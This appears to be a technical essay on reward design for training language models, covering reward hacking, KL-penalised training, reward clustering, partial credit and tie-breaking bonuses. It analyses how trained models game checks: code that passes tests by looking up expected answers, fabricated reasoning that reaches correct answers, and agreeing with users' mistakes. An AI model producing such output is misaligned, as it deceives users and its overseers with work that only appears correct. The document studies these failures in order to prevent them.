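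Grouping outcomes into a cell helps more when they are attainable in different circumstances. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable with probability 0.001. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the cell is attainable with probability 0.001 and the factor 1/p stays at 1,000. If their attainability is independent, at least one is attainable with probability 0.63, and the factor falls to 1.6. The members of a broad cell such as "the grid stays up" are probably attainable in very different circumstances, so a proxy that detects the cell might need far less information than the outcome-by-outcome bound implies.

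Limiting capability changes the result because the system no longer searches for the outcome with the highest proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues add a KL penalty that keeps the system close to the best uninformed policies. They prove that, for any positive budget of bits, optimising some proxy within that budget at some strength does better than those starting policies. This requires only that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others.

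The covariance formula for KL-penalised training shows why so little information can be enough. Optimising a proxy with even a slight positive correlation with utility raises expected utility at first. The theorem does not specify how strongly to optimise, and the table above shows how harmful optimising too strongly can be.

Marklund and colleagues also propose correcting the proxy while the system acts. The designer can respond to behaviour she sees, and the system can ask about outcomes when it is unsure. In the simplified case with labels, a designer who first learned which label was attainable would have to identify only one safe outcome rather than one per label. The researchers leave to future work the question of when such corrections prevent catastrophe. Feedback cannot undo an irreversible outcome or correct problems that raters don't notice.

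### Compression as an explanation of reward hacking

These results let us test the claim that hacking follows from compressing a complex objective into a simple score. In one passage, Wang and colleagues call hacking the "inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". Their full hypothesis is more careful, and attributes hacking to the interaction of objective compression, strong optimisation, and the mutual adaptation of model and evaluator.

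Compression is neither sufficient nor necessary for a reward to be hackable. A constant reward compresses the objective completely, since it puts every response in one class, but it is unhackable whatever the utility because nothing can raise it. The earlier rewards of 0, 2 and 3 for utilities of 0, 1 and 3 were hackable even though they gave each utility a different reward.

Maximising expected reward gives a model no reason to prefer one response to another in the same class, so merging responses by itself only makes the model indifferent between them. This counts against Wang and colleagues' further argument that optimisation forces a model into the proxy's "null space", meaning changes that do not affect the proxy reward. Harm requires either that the reward favours worse responses over better ones, at least on average, or that something else selects bad responses within a class.

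Several of the survey's examples are reversals, in which the worse response has the higher reward and training therefore moves towards it. Reward models that learn from human choices often score a padded answer above a better short one, and an answer that agrees with a user's mistake above one that corrects it.

A check on the answer gives fabricated reasoning that ends in a correct answer the same reward as sound reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that training favours the fabrication when it takes less effort or is more reliable to produce. Since the check puts both in the same class, this pressure must come from something else. If developers subtract a small penalty for length and the deceptive code C is shorter than the sound repair A, C now has the higher total reward. Training can also favour a response because it is easier to learn or starts with a higher probability under the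 reference policy, even though neither property appears in the reward. Such pressures can also favour good responses, for instance when the honest method is shorter.

The theorem about lotteries does not contradict this. When the reward for A and B rose to 0.31 and utility fell to 0.65, the whole loss came from the move from A to B, which the reward does not encourage. The move from F to A, which it does encourage, raised utility. The switch from E to an even lottery between A and F can be divided in the same way. Moving half the probability from E to A raises utility by 3.5, and moving the other half from E to F lowers it by 4.

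This division can show why a particular training run did harm. Suppose training on the test reward raises the first repair model's pass rate from 0.40 to 0.83, but all its passing responses become C. Expected utility falls from 0.90 to −3.58. With the reference ratios intact, the higher pass rate would have raised utility by 2.59, so the shift within the classes lowered it by 7.07. For the second model, which favoured C from the start, the same rise in the pass rate lowers utility even without a shift within classes. Keeping the reference ratios would have prevented the first loss, but preventing the second requires a different reward or reference policy.

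## How finely a reward should distinguish responses

Developers who replace a reward have to decide how finely the new one should distinguish responses. A coarse reward gives the same score to responses of unequal utility. For example, the repair tests give a 1 to both the sound repair A and the deceptive code C. A finer reward could score A and C differently, but it may also give different scores to equally good responses, and training then favours whichever scores higher.

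In the exact theory of KL-penalised training, moving probability between two equally good responses leaves expected utility unchanged. But giving them different rewards does harm because a network learns general habits. If hedged correct answers score slightly higher than equally good plain ones, the model may hedge more and more, until its answers get worse.

Group-relative training can turn small differences in reward into large differences in advantage. Skywork scored five of the correct Wimbledon answers at −1.3, −1.7, −8.2, −15.4 and −19.3. Their average is −9.2 and their standard deviation is 7.2, so the highest-scoring answer, "Novak Djokovic", gets an advantage of 1.09 and the lowest-scoring, "Robert Farah", gets −1.40. Equal rewards would have given every answer an advantage of zero. Dividing all five rewards by 1,000 would barely change the advantages, because the standard deviation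 would shrink in proportion.

### Perfect ranking and constant splitting

Viswanathan and colleagues argue for coarser scoring using two measures. Discriminative ability is how often the better response scores higher, and specificity is how often equally good responses tie. Two scores count as tied if they differ by no more than a tolerance ε.

At a tolerance of 3, Skywork correctly ranks 10 of the Wimbledon prompt's 12 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, giving it a discriminative ability of 83.3 per cent. Both failures involve Farah, a right answer that scored 0.5 below one wrong answer and 2.6 above the other, which is within the tolerance. The prompt also has 16 pairs of equally good answers, 15 with two right answers and one with two wrong answers. The paper reports a specificity of 25 per cent, which means four of these pairs tie, but its printed scores allow at most three ties, or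 19 per cent. On either figure, Skywork separates at least three quarters of the pairs it should tie.

A reward model can rank every pair of responses with unequal utility correctly and still give different scores to responses with equal utility. Suppose that utility is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that the reward is the utility plus random noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Right answers then score between 0.5 and 1.5, and wrong ones between −0.5 and 0.5. Every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, but two right answers practically never get the same score. At a tolerance of zero, discriminative ability is 100 per cent and specificity is 0.

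Raising the tolerance improves specificity at the expense of discriminative ability. To see by how much, plot the noise in the two scores as a point in a square with sides of length 1. Two equally good answers differ by more than ε when the point falls in one of two corner triangles, each with legs of length 1 − ε. The triangles have a total area of (1 − ε)², so

Specificity = 1 − (1 − ε)² = 2ε − ε²

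A right answer fails to beat a wrong one by more than ε when the noise favours the wrong answer by at least 1 − ε. That region is a single triangle with legs of length ε, so

Discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

| Tolerance ε | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 1/3 | 94% | 56% | 75% |
| 2/3 | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

The average of the two measures is ½ + ε − ¾ε². Its slope, 1 − 3ε/2, is zero at a tolerance of ε = 2/3, where the average reaches its maximum of 5/6. But a cutoff at 0.5 gives every right answer a 1 and every wrong answer a 0, so both measures reach 100 per cent.

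The cutoff does much better because the noise is never large enough to move an answer across it. Viswanathan and colleagues also analyse normally distributed noise, which has no such limit. If its standard deviation is half the gap between right and wrong answers, then by their formulas the raw reward ranks 92 per cent of unequal pairs correctly, against 71 per cent for the best cutoff, but the cutoff raises specificity from 0 to 73 per cent. They prove that the cutoff has the higher average at every tolerance below the gap between the classes, although with this noise its lead can shrink to about 4 points. The result assumes that the developers know where to put the cutoff.

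### Grouping rewards by their uncertainty

In practice nobody knows where the classes lie, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them from the reward model's own uncertainty. Their method, *reward clustering*, works on any neural reward model without retraining it:

1. Score every response in the batch.
2. Score each response four more times with *dropout*, which switches off a random 2 per cent of the network's units, and take the standard deviation of those scores as the uncertainty.
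3. For each pair, calculate the probability that the true rewards differ by less than a chosen amount Δ, assuming normally distributed errors.
4. Join responses into clusters, but only where every pair in a cluster has a probability above a chosen level p*.
5. Rank the clusters by average reward and replace the rewards with consecutive whole numbers.

The fourth step deals with the problem that near-ties are not transitive. Suppose Skywork's uncertainty is 2 for each of seven Wimbledon answers, with the paper's settings for that model, Δ = 10 and p* = 0.8. Djokovic, Barbora Strýcová and Hsieh Su-wei form the upper cluster. Juan Sebastián Cabal and Farah, which are also correct answers, are in the lower cluster with the two wrong ones. The rewards for Hsieh and Cabal have a 0.84 probability of being within 10 of each other, above the required 0.8, but the two answers are in different clusters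 because Cabal's reward is too far from Djokovic's.

In this example, clustering ties 5 of the 11 equal pairs and correctly ranks 6 of the 10 unequal pairs. The raw scores tie none of the equal pairs but correctly rank 9 of the unequal ones. Clustering can give Djokovic and Hsieh the same reward even though Skywork scores Djokovic higher, but it cannot account for Farah having won a title, because processing a reward never restores a distinction that the reward lacks. The whole numbers also discard the size of the gap between clusters, and a response's reward now depends on which other responses are in its batch.

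The added scoring made training take about 15 per cent longer. Varying the number of dropout samples between 3 and 12 made almost no difference to the results. Most reward models are trained without dropout, and for these it gives only a rough estimate of uncertainty.

### What coarser rewards changed in practice

*RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2026) tests reward models on new human prompts. Its Ties subset contains questions with one or more correct answers and at least three incorrect ones. Viswanathan and colleagues treated all correct answers to a question as equally good and all incorrect ones as equally bad. They counted gaps of up to a tenth of the spread within a prompt as ties.

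| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, clustered | Specificity, raw | Specificity, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

The average of specificity and discriminative ability rose for all four models, by 1.5 to 11.4 points. Coarseness alone did not produce the gain. Splitting each batch at its median reward raised specificity to about 60 per cent but cut discriminative ability to about 67 per cent, so the average fell below that of the raw rewards.

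An unweighted average gives equal weight to a lost distinction and an avoided split. The benchmark's own accuracy score is stricter because it requires every correct answer to score higher than every incorrect one. By that measure, clustering lowered Skywork V1 from 99.0 to 74.5 per cent and GRM from 83.3 to 35.3 per cent. Whether this matters depends on how training uses the rewards, so the researchers also trained models on them.

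In a controlled simulation, reward models were trained on two kinds of comparison. In most pairs, the preferred response was the one that followed an instruction correctly. In the rest, both answers were equally correct, and the preferred one had more hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". When hedging pairs made up 20 per cent of the data, training on the raw reward first improved correctness and then damaged it. Asked a riddle whose answer is a casino, the model eventually put "possibly" in nearly every sentence. With clustered rewards, it hedged less, stayed accurate and settled on a plain answer. Cutting off extreme rewards worked well with 10 per cent hedging pairs but failed badly with 20 per cent.

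This experiment shows why a small split can matter. On the responses the model first wrote, correctness outweighed hedging. Training then produced responses with far more hedging, and correctness no longer outweighed it.

Viswanathan and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, using the four real reward models, two strengths of KL penalty and three random seeds. They tested it on instruction following (IFEval), school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH). Before this training it scored 77.5, 77.3 and 47.2 per cent. Clustering improved 10 of the 24 comparisons by more than one standard deviation, and the paper counts none of the other 14 as a significant loss. The MATH results show where the gains came from:

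| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw | Weak penalty, clustered | Strong penalty, raw | Strong penalty, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

Clustering helped most with ArmoRM, where training on raw rewards had severely damaged the model. Even then, the clustered runs stayed below the starting score of 47.2, so clustering limited the damage but did not make ArmoRM a good reward model to train on. Clustering made little difference with Skywork V1. With Skywork V2, the score fell from 51.6 to 33.4. The only reason this drop isn't counted as a loss is that one of the three runs collapsed, which made the margin of error very large. In that run, the model answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question, a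 failure that also occurred with raw rewards. All the evidence comes from one base model and one training algorithm.

Developers can also train a reward model to recognise levels of quality. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, added quality-level labels to the training data and reported accuracy gains of 2.9 to 7.4 per cent over earlier reward models. Such gains do not establish that a model gives different scores to equally good responses less often, because accuracy on ordinary comparisons gives little weight to ties.

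### Partial credit for wrong answers

*Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) compared pass/fail scoring with partial credit on physics olympiad problems. The pass/fail reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The partial-credit reward added 0.10 for marking a final answer, 0.15 for using recognisable units and 0.20 for writing a formula that software could parse. It subtracted 0.25 for breaking a conservation law and capped the total at 1.

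Because of the cap, a correct answer that breaks no conservation law scores 1 however it is presented, so the bonuses mostly affect how the wrong answers rank. The finer reward changed the order of 14.3 per cent of the pairs within groups compared with the pass/fail reward, and 87 per cent of those changes were among wrong answers.

Yang gives an example in which the correct force is 19.6 newtons and four of eight responses reach it. The other four get these rewards:

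| Wrong response | Pass/fail reward | Partial-credit reward | Advantage with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.0, with units and a formula | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 42.0, with a formula but no units | 0 | 0.30 | −0.83 |
| 19.8, with units but no formula | 0 | 0.25 | −0.96 |
| No final answer | 0 | 0 | −1.59 |

The advantages follow from the listed rewards and differ slightly from those Yang prints. Under pass/fail scoring, all four responses would have an advantage of −1. With partial credit, training discourages the neat answer of 42.0 less than the near miss of 19.8. If a group contained only these four responses, pass/fail scoring would give no training signal, while the finer reward would give the neat 42.0 an advantage of +1.23 and reinforce it.

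Dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages a variance of 1 under any reward that varies within the group, so the maximum variance that Yang attributes to pass/fail rewards is not specific to them. Yang's argument is still useful in showing that distinctions must share this fixed amount. In the example with eight responses, pass/fail scoring puts all of the variance between right and wrong answers, while the finer reward puts 91 per cent there and 9 per cent on presentation.

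Yang trained a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters on each reward for the same number of steps. Pass/fail scoring gave better results than partial credit on PhysReason (32.2 per cent against 23.3), OlympiadBench (45.4 against 40.5) and a new set of olympiad problems (25.6 against 19.2). Partial credit did slightly better on a fourth set with open-ended answers (37.7 against 37.0) and on multiple-choice questions.

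These figures come from a single seed. Over three seeds, the pass/fail model's PhysReason score had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so its 8.9-point lead there may partly reflect the choice of seed. On OlympiadBench and the new problems, its leads were about three times the variation between seeds or more. The comparison is evidence against these particular bonuses, which mostly reward presentation, but credit for a correct intermediate force or energy might have done better.

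### Small bonuses that break ties

Some ties do enough harm to justify finer scoring. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) argues that when several responses share the highest reward, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can abruptly move the optimum from one to another. Xu uses this to explain why models suddenly adopt an unwanted style, and why a slight bonus for correct formatting or a slight penalty for wordiness can correct one.

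The effect is easy to prove for a finite set of responses. Let b(y) be a bonus between 0 and 1, and let δ be the gap between the highest reward and the next highest. If training maximises r(y) + εb(y) with ε smaller than δ, every best response is in the top reward class and has the largest bonus in that class. A response in the top class scores at least its original reward. Any other response starts at least δ lower and gains at most ε, so its total is still lower.

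The repair tests score passing code 1 higher than failing code, so a bonus of 0.1 is too small to reverse that order. Suppose the developers give this bonus to passing code that computes its results instead of looking them up in a list. A and B get the bonus, and C does not. If failing code could also get it, the false claim F could outscore D, the honest admission of failure.

Now suppose the developers prefer short code and subtract 0.002 per line from the score of each passing repair. If A has 40 lines, B has 60 and C has 10, then C scores 0.98, A 0.92 and B 0.88. The table gives the expected utility of the KL-penalised optimum under the original reference policy.

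| β | Tests only | Bonus for general code | Penalty for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.49 | 3.95 | 3.07 |
| 0.1 | 4.50 | 6.10 | 2.58 |
| Limit as β goes to 0 | 4.50 | 7.33 | −4.00 |

The bonus and the length penalty are about equally small, and neither changes which responses pass. In the limit, the bonus raises expected utility by more than 60 per cent, while the length penalty makes the model write deceptive code every time.

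With the penalty, policies change smoothly. Giving one of two tied responses a bonus of ε multiplies its odds against the other by e^(ε/β), which is 1.22 for a bonus of 0.1 at β = 0.5 and 2.72 at β = 0.1. Xu proves a similar result for an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability. The entropy bonus removes the abrupt jumps but makes behaviour more random.

Group-relative training makes the size of the bonus matter much less. If a group contains five copies of A and three of C, the tests alone give each response an advantage of zero. Adding any bonus for general code, whether 0.1 or 0.001, gives each A an advantage of 0.77 and each C one of −1.29. As the model improves and every response passes the tests in more groups, the tie-breaker supplies a growing share of the training signal, so even a small length penalty may eventually supply most of it.

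### Scoring the steps

A *process reward* scores the steps of a response as well as its result. For 16/64, it could distinguish the answer that divides both numbers by 16 from the one that strikes out the 6s. Extra reward levels can also help developers monitor training, as Cole found when adding a third grade revealed changes that couldn't be seen with pass/fail grading.

How the developers combine the step scores determines what training encourages. Suppose each step gets 1 if it is valid and 0 if not. If the reward is the average, a solution with one false step and one true step scores 0.5. Adding eight trivial true steps, such as restating the question, raises that to 0.9 without fixing the false step. Summing the scores would reward the padding even more directly. Taking the lowest score removes this incentive, because one false step keeps the solution at 0 however long it is. But it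 also gives a solution with a single mistake the same score as one that is wrong throughout.

A step grader also has to judge whether steps are valid, and the model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Xie and colleagues raised this objection to learned graders. But the puzzle experiments of Yu and colleagues give some reason for optimism, because rewarding the reasoning generally improved it with little loss of accuracy.

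### Correcting one bias can release another

Developers might instead keep a fine-grained reward and remove the distinctions they know to be spurious. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this with linear probes, which detect a property from a network's internal activations. The correction significantly reduced biases towards length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer, without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. Simple corrections did not remove the more complex biases towards agreeing with the user and towards the style of particular models.

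Even a successful correction can change the pressure on other properties. As the KL penalty weakens, the average of any property of the responses changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward, just as utility does. Suppose that, with every property measured in standard deviations, the reward contains 0.5 × length + 0.3 × confidence, and that nothing else in it is related to either. If longer answers tend to sound less confident, with a correlation of −0.6, the covariance of reward and confidence is

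0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0

Training therefore makes answers longer but doesn't initially change how confident they sound. If the developers remove the length term, the covariance becomes 0.3, and the model starts to sound more confident whether or not it has reason to. The reward already favored confidence, but the length term had cancelled the effect.

A positive correlation causes a different problem. If long answers also tend to have more headings and the reward favours headings, answers will keep getting longer even after the length term is removed. Someone who checked only length in the first case, or only the formula in the second, would wrongly conclude that the correction had worked.

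### How to test an added distinction

The same calculus gives a test for any distinction that developers might add. Let t(y) be the new score and ε its weight. At the KL-penalised optimum, raising ε changes expected utility at the rate

dE[u]/dε = Cov(t, u) / β

A small addition helps if the covariance of t and u under the trained policy is positive, and hurts if it is negative.

Whether rewarding brevity helps or harms can depend on the policy. Let t be minus the number of lines divided by 100. If the model always passes and gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, the covariance is −0.79, so rewarding brevity does harm. If it never gives C, and gives A a third of the time and B the rest, the covariance is +0.18, because A is both shorter and better than B. Developers who checked brevity on repairs by honest programmers would find that shorter repairs tend to be better,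 and would then reward brevity in a model that writes C.

The test therefore needs responses from the model in training, and judges whose earlier judgements were not used to build the reward. The developers could collect pairs of responses that the old reward scores equally and the new score separates, and ask the judges which response is better, without showing them the scores. Judges should also be able to call two responses equally good. If they do so for most pairs, the new score is mainly separating responses that people consider equally good. Across 200 pairs where the judges do prefer one response, a score based on an irrelevant distinction would agree with them about half the time, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so agreement of 60 per cent would be hard to attribute to chance.

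Agreement is still not enough, because it ignores how much better one response is than the other. Suppose the model gives C only 5 per cent of the time, with A and B sharing the rest in the ratio 1:2. Brevity then picks the better response in 81 per cent of the pairs with different responses, but its covariance with utility is −0.06, because the few pairs it gets wrong include code that harms the user. Judges should therefore rate how large the difference is, and developers should deliberately look for rare, harmful responses, then weight them by their true frequency in the final estimate.

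Before training, the developers can preview the new reward's effect by drawing many responses from the reference model and keeping those that score highest under it. They should repeat the test during training because the responses change. In the hedging simulation, correctness rose before it fell, so the reward would have looked sound in a single early check. Judges also need to be able to detect the difference they are judging. Someone who only reads A and C may miss the list of expected values, but running both on inputs outside the test suite would reveal it.
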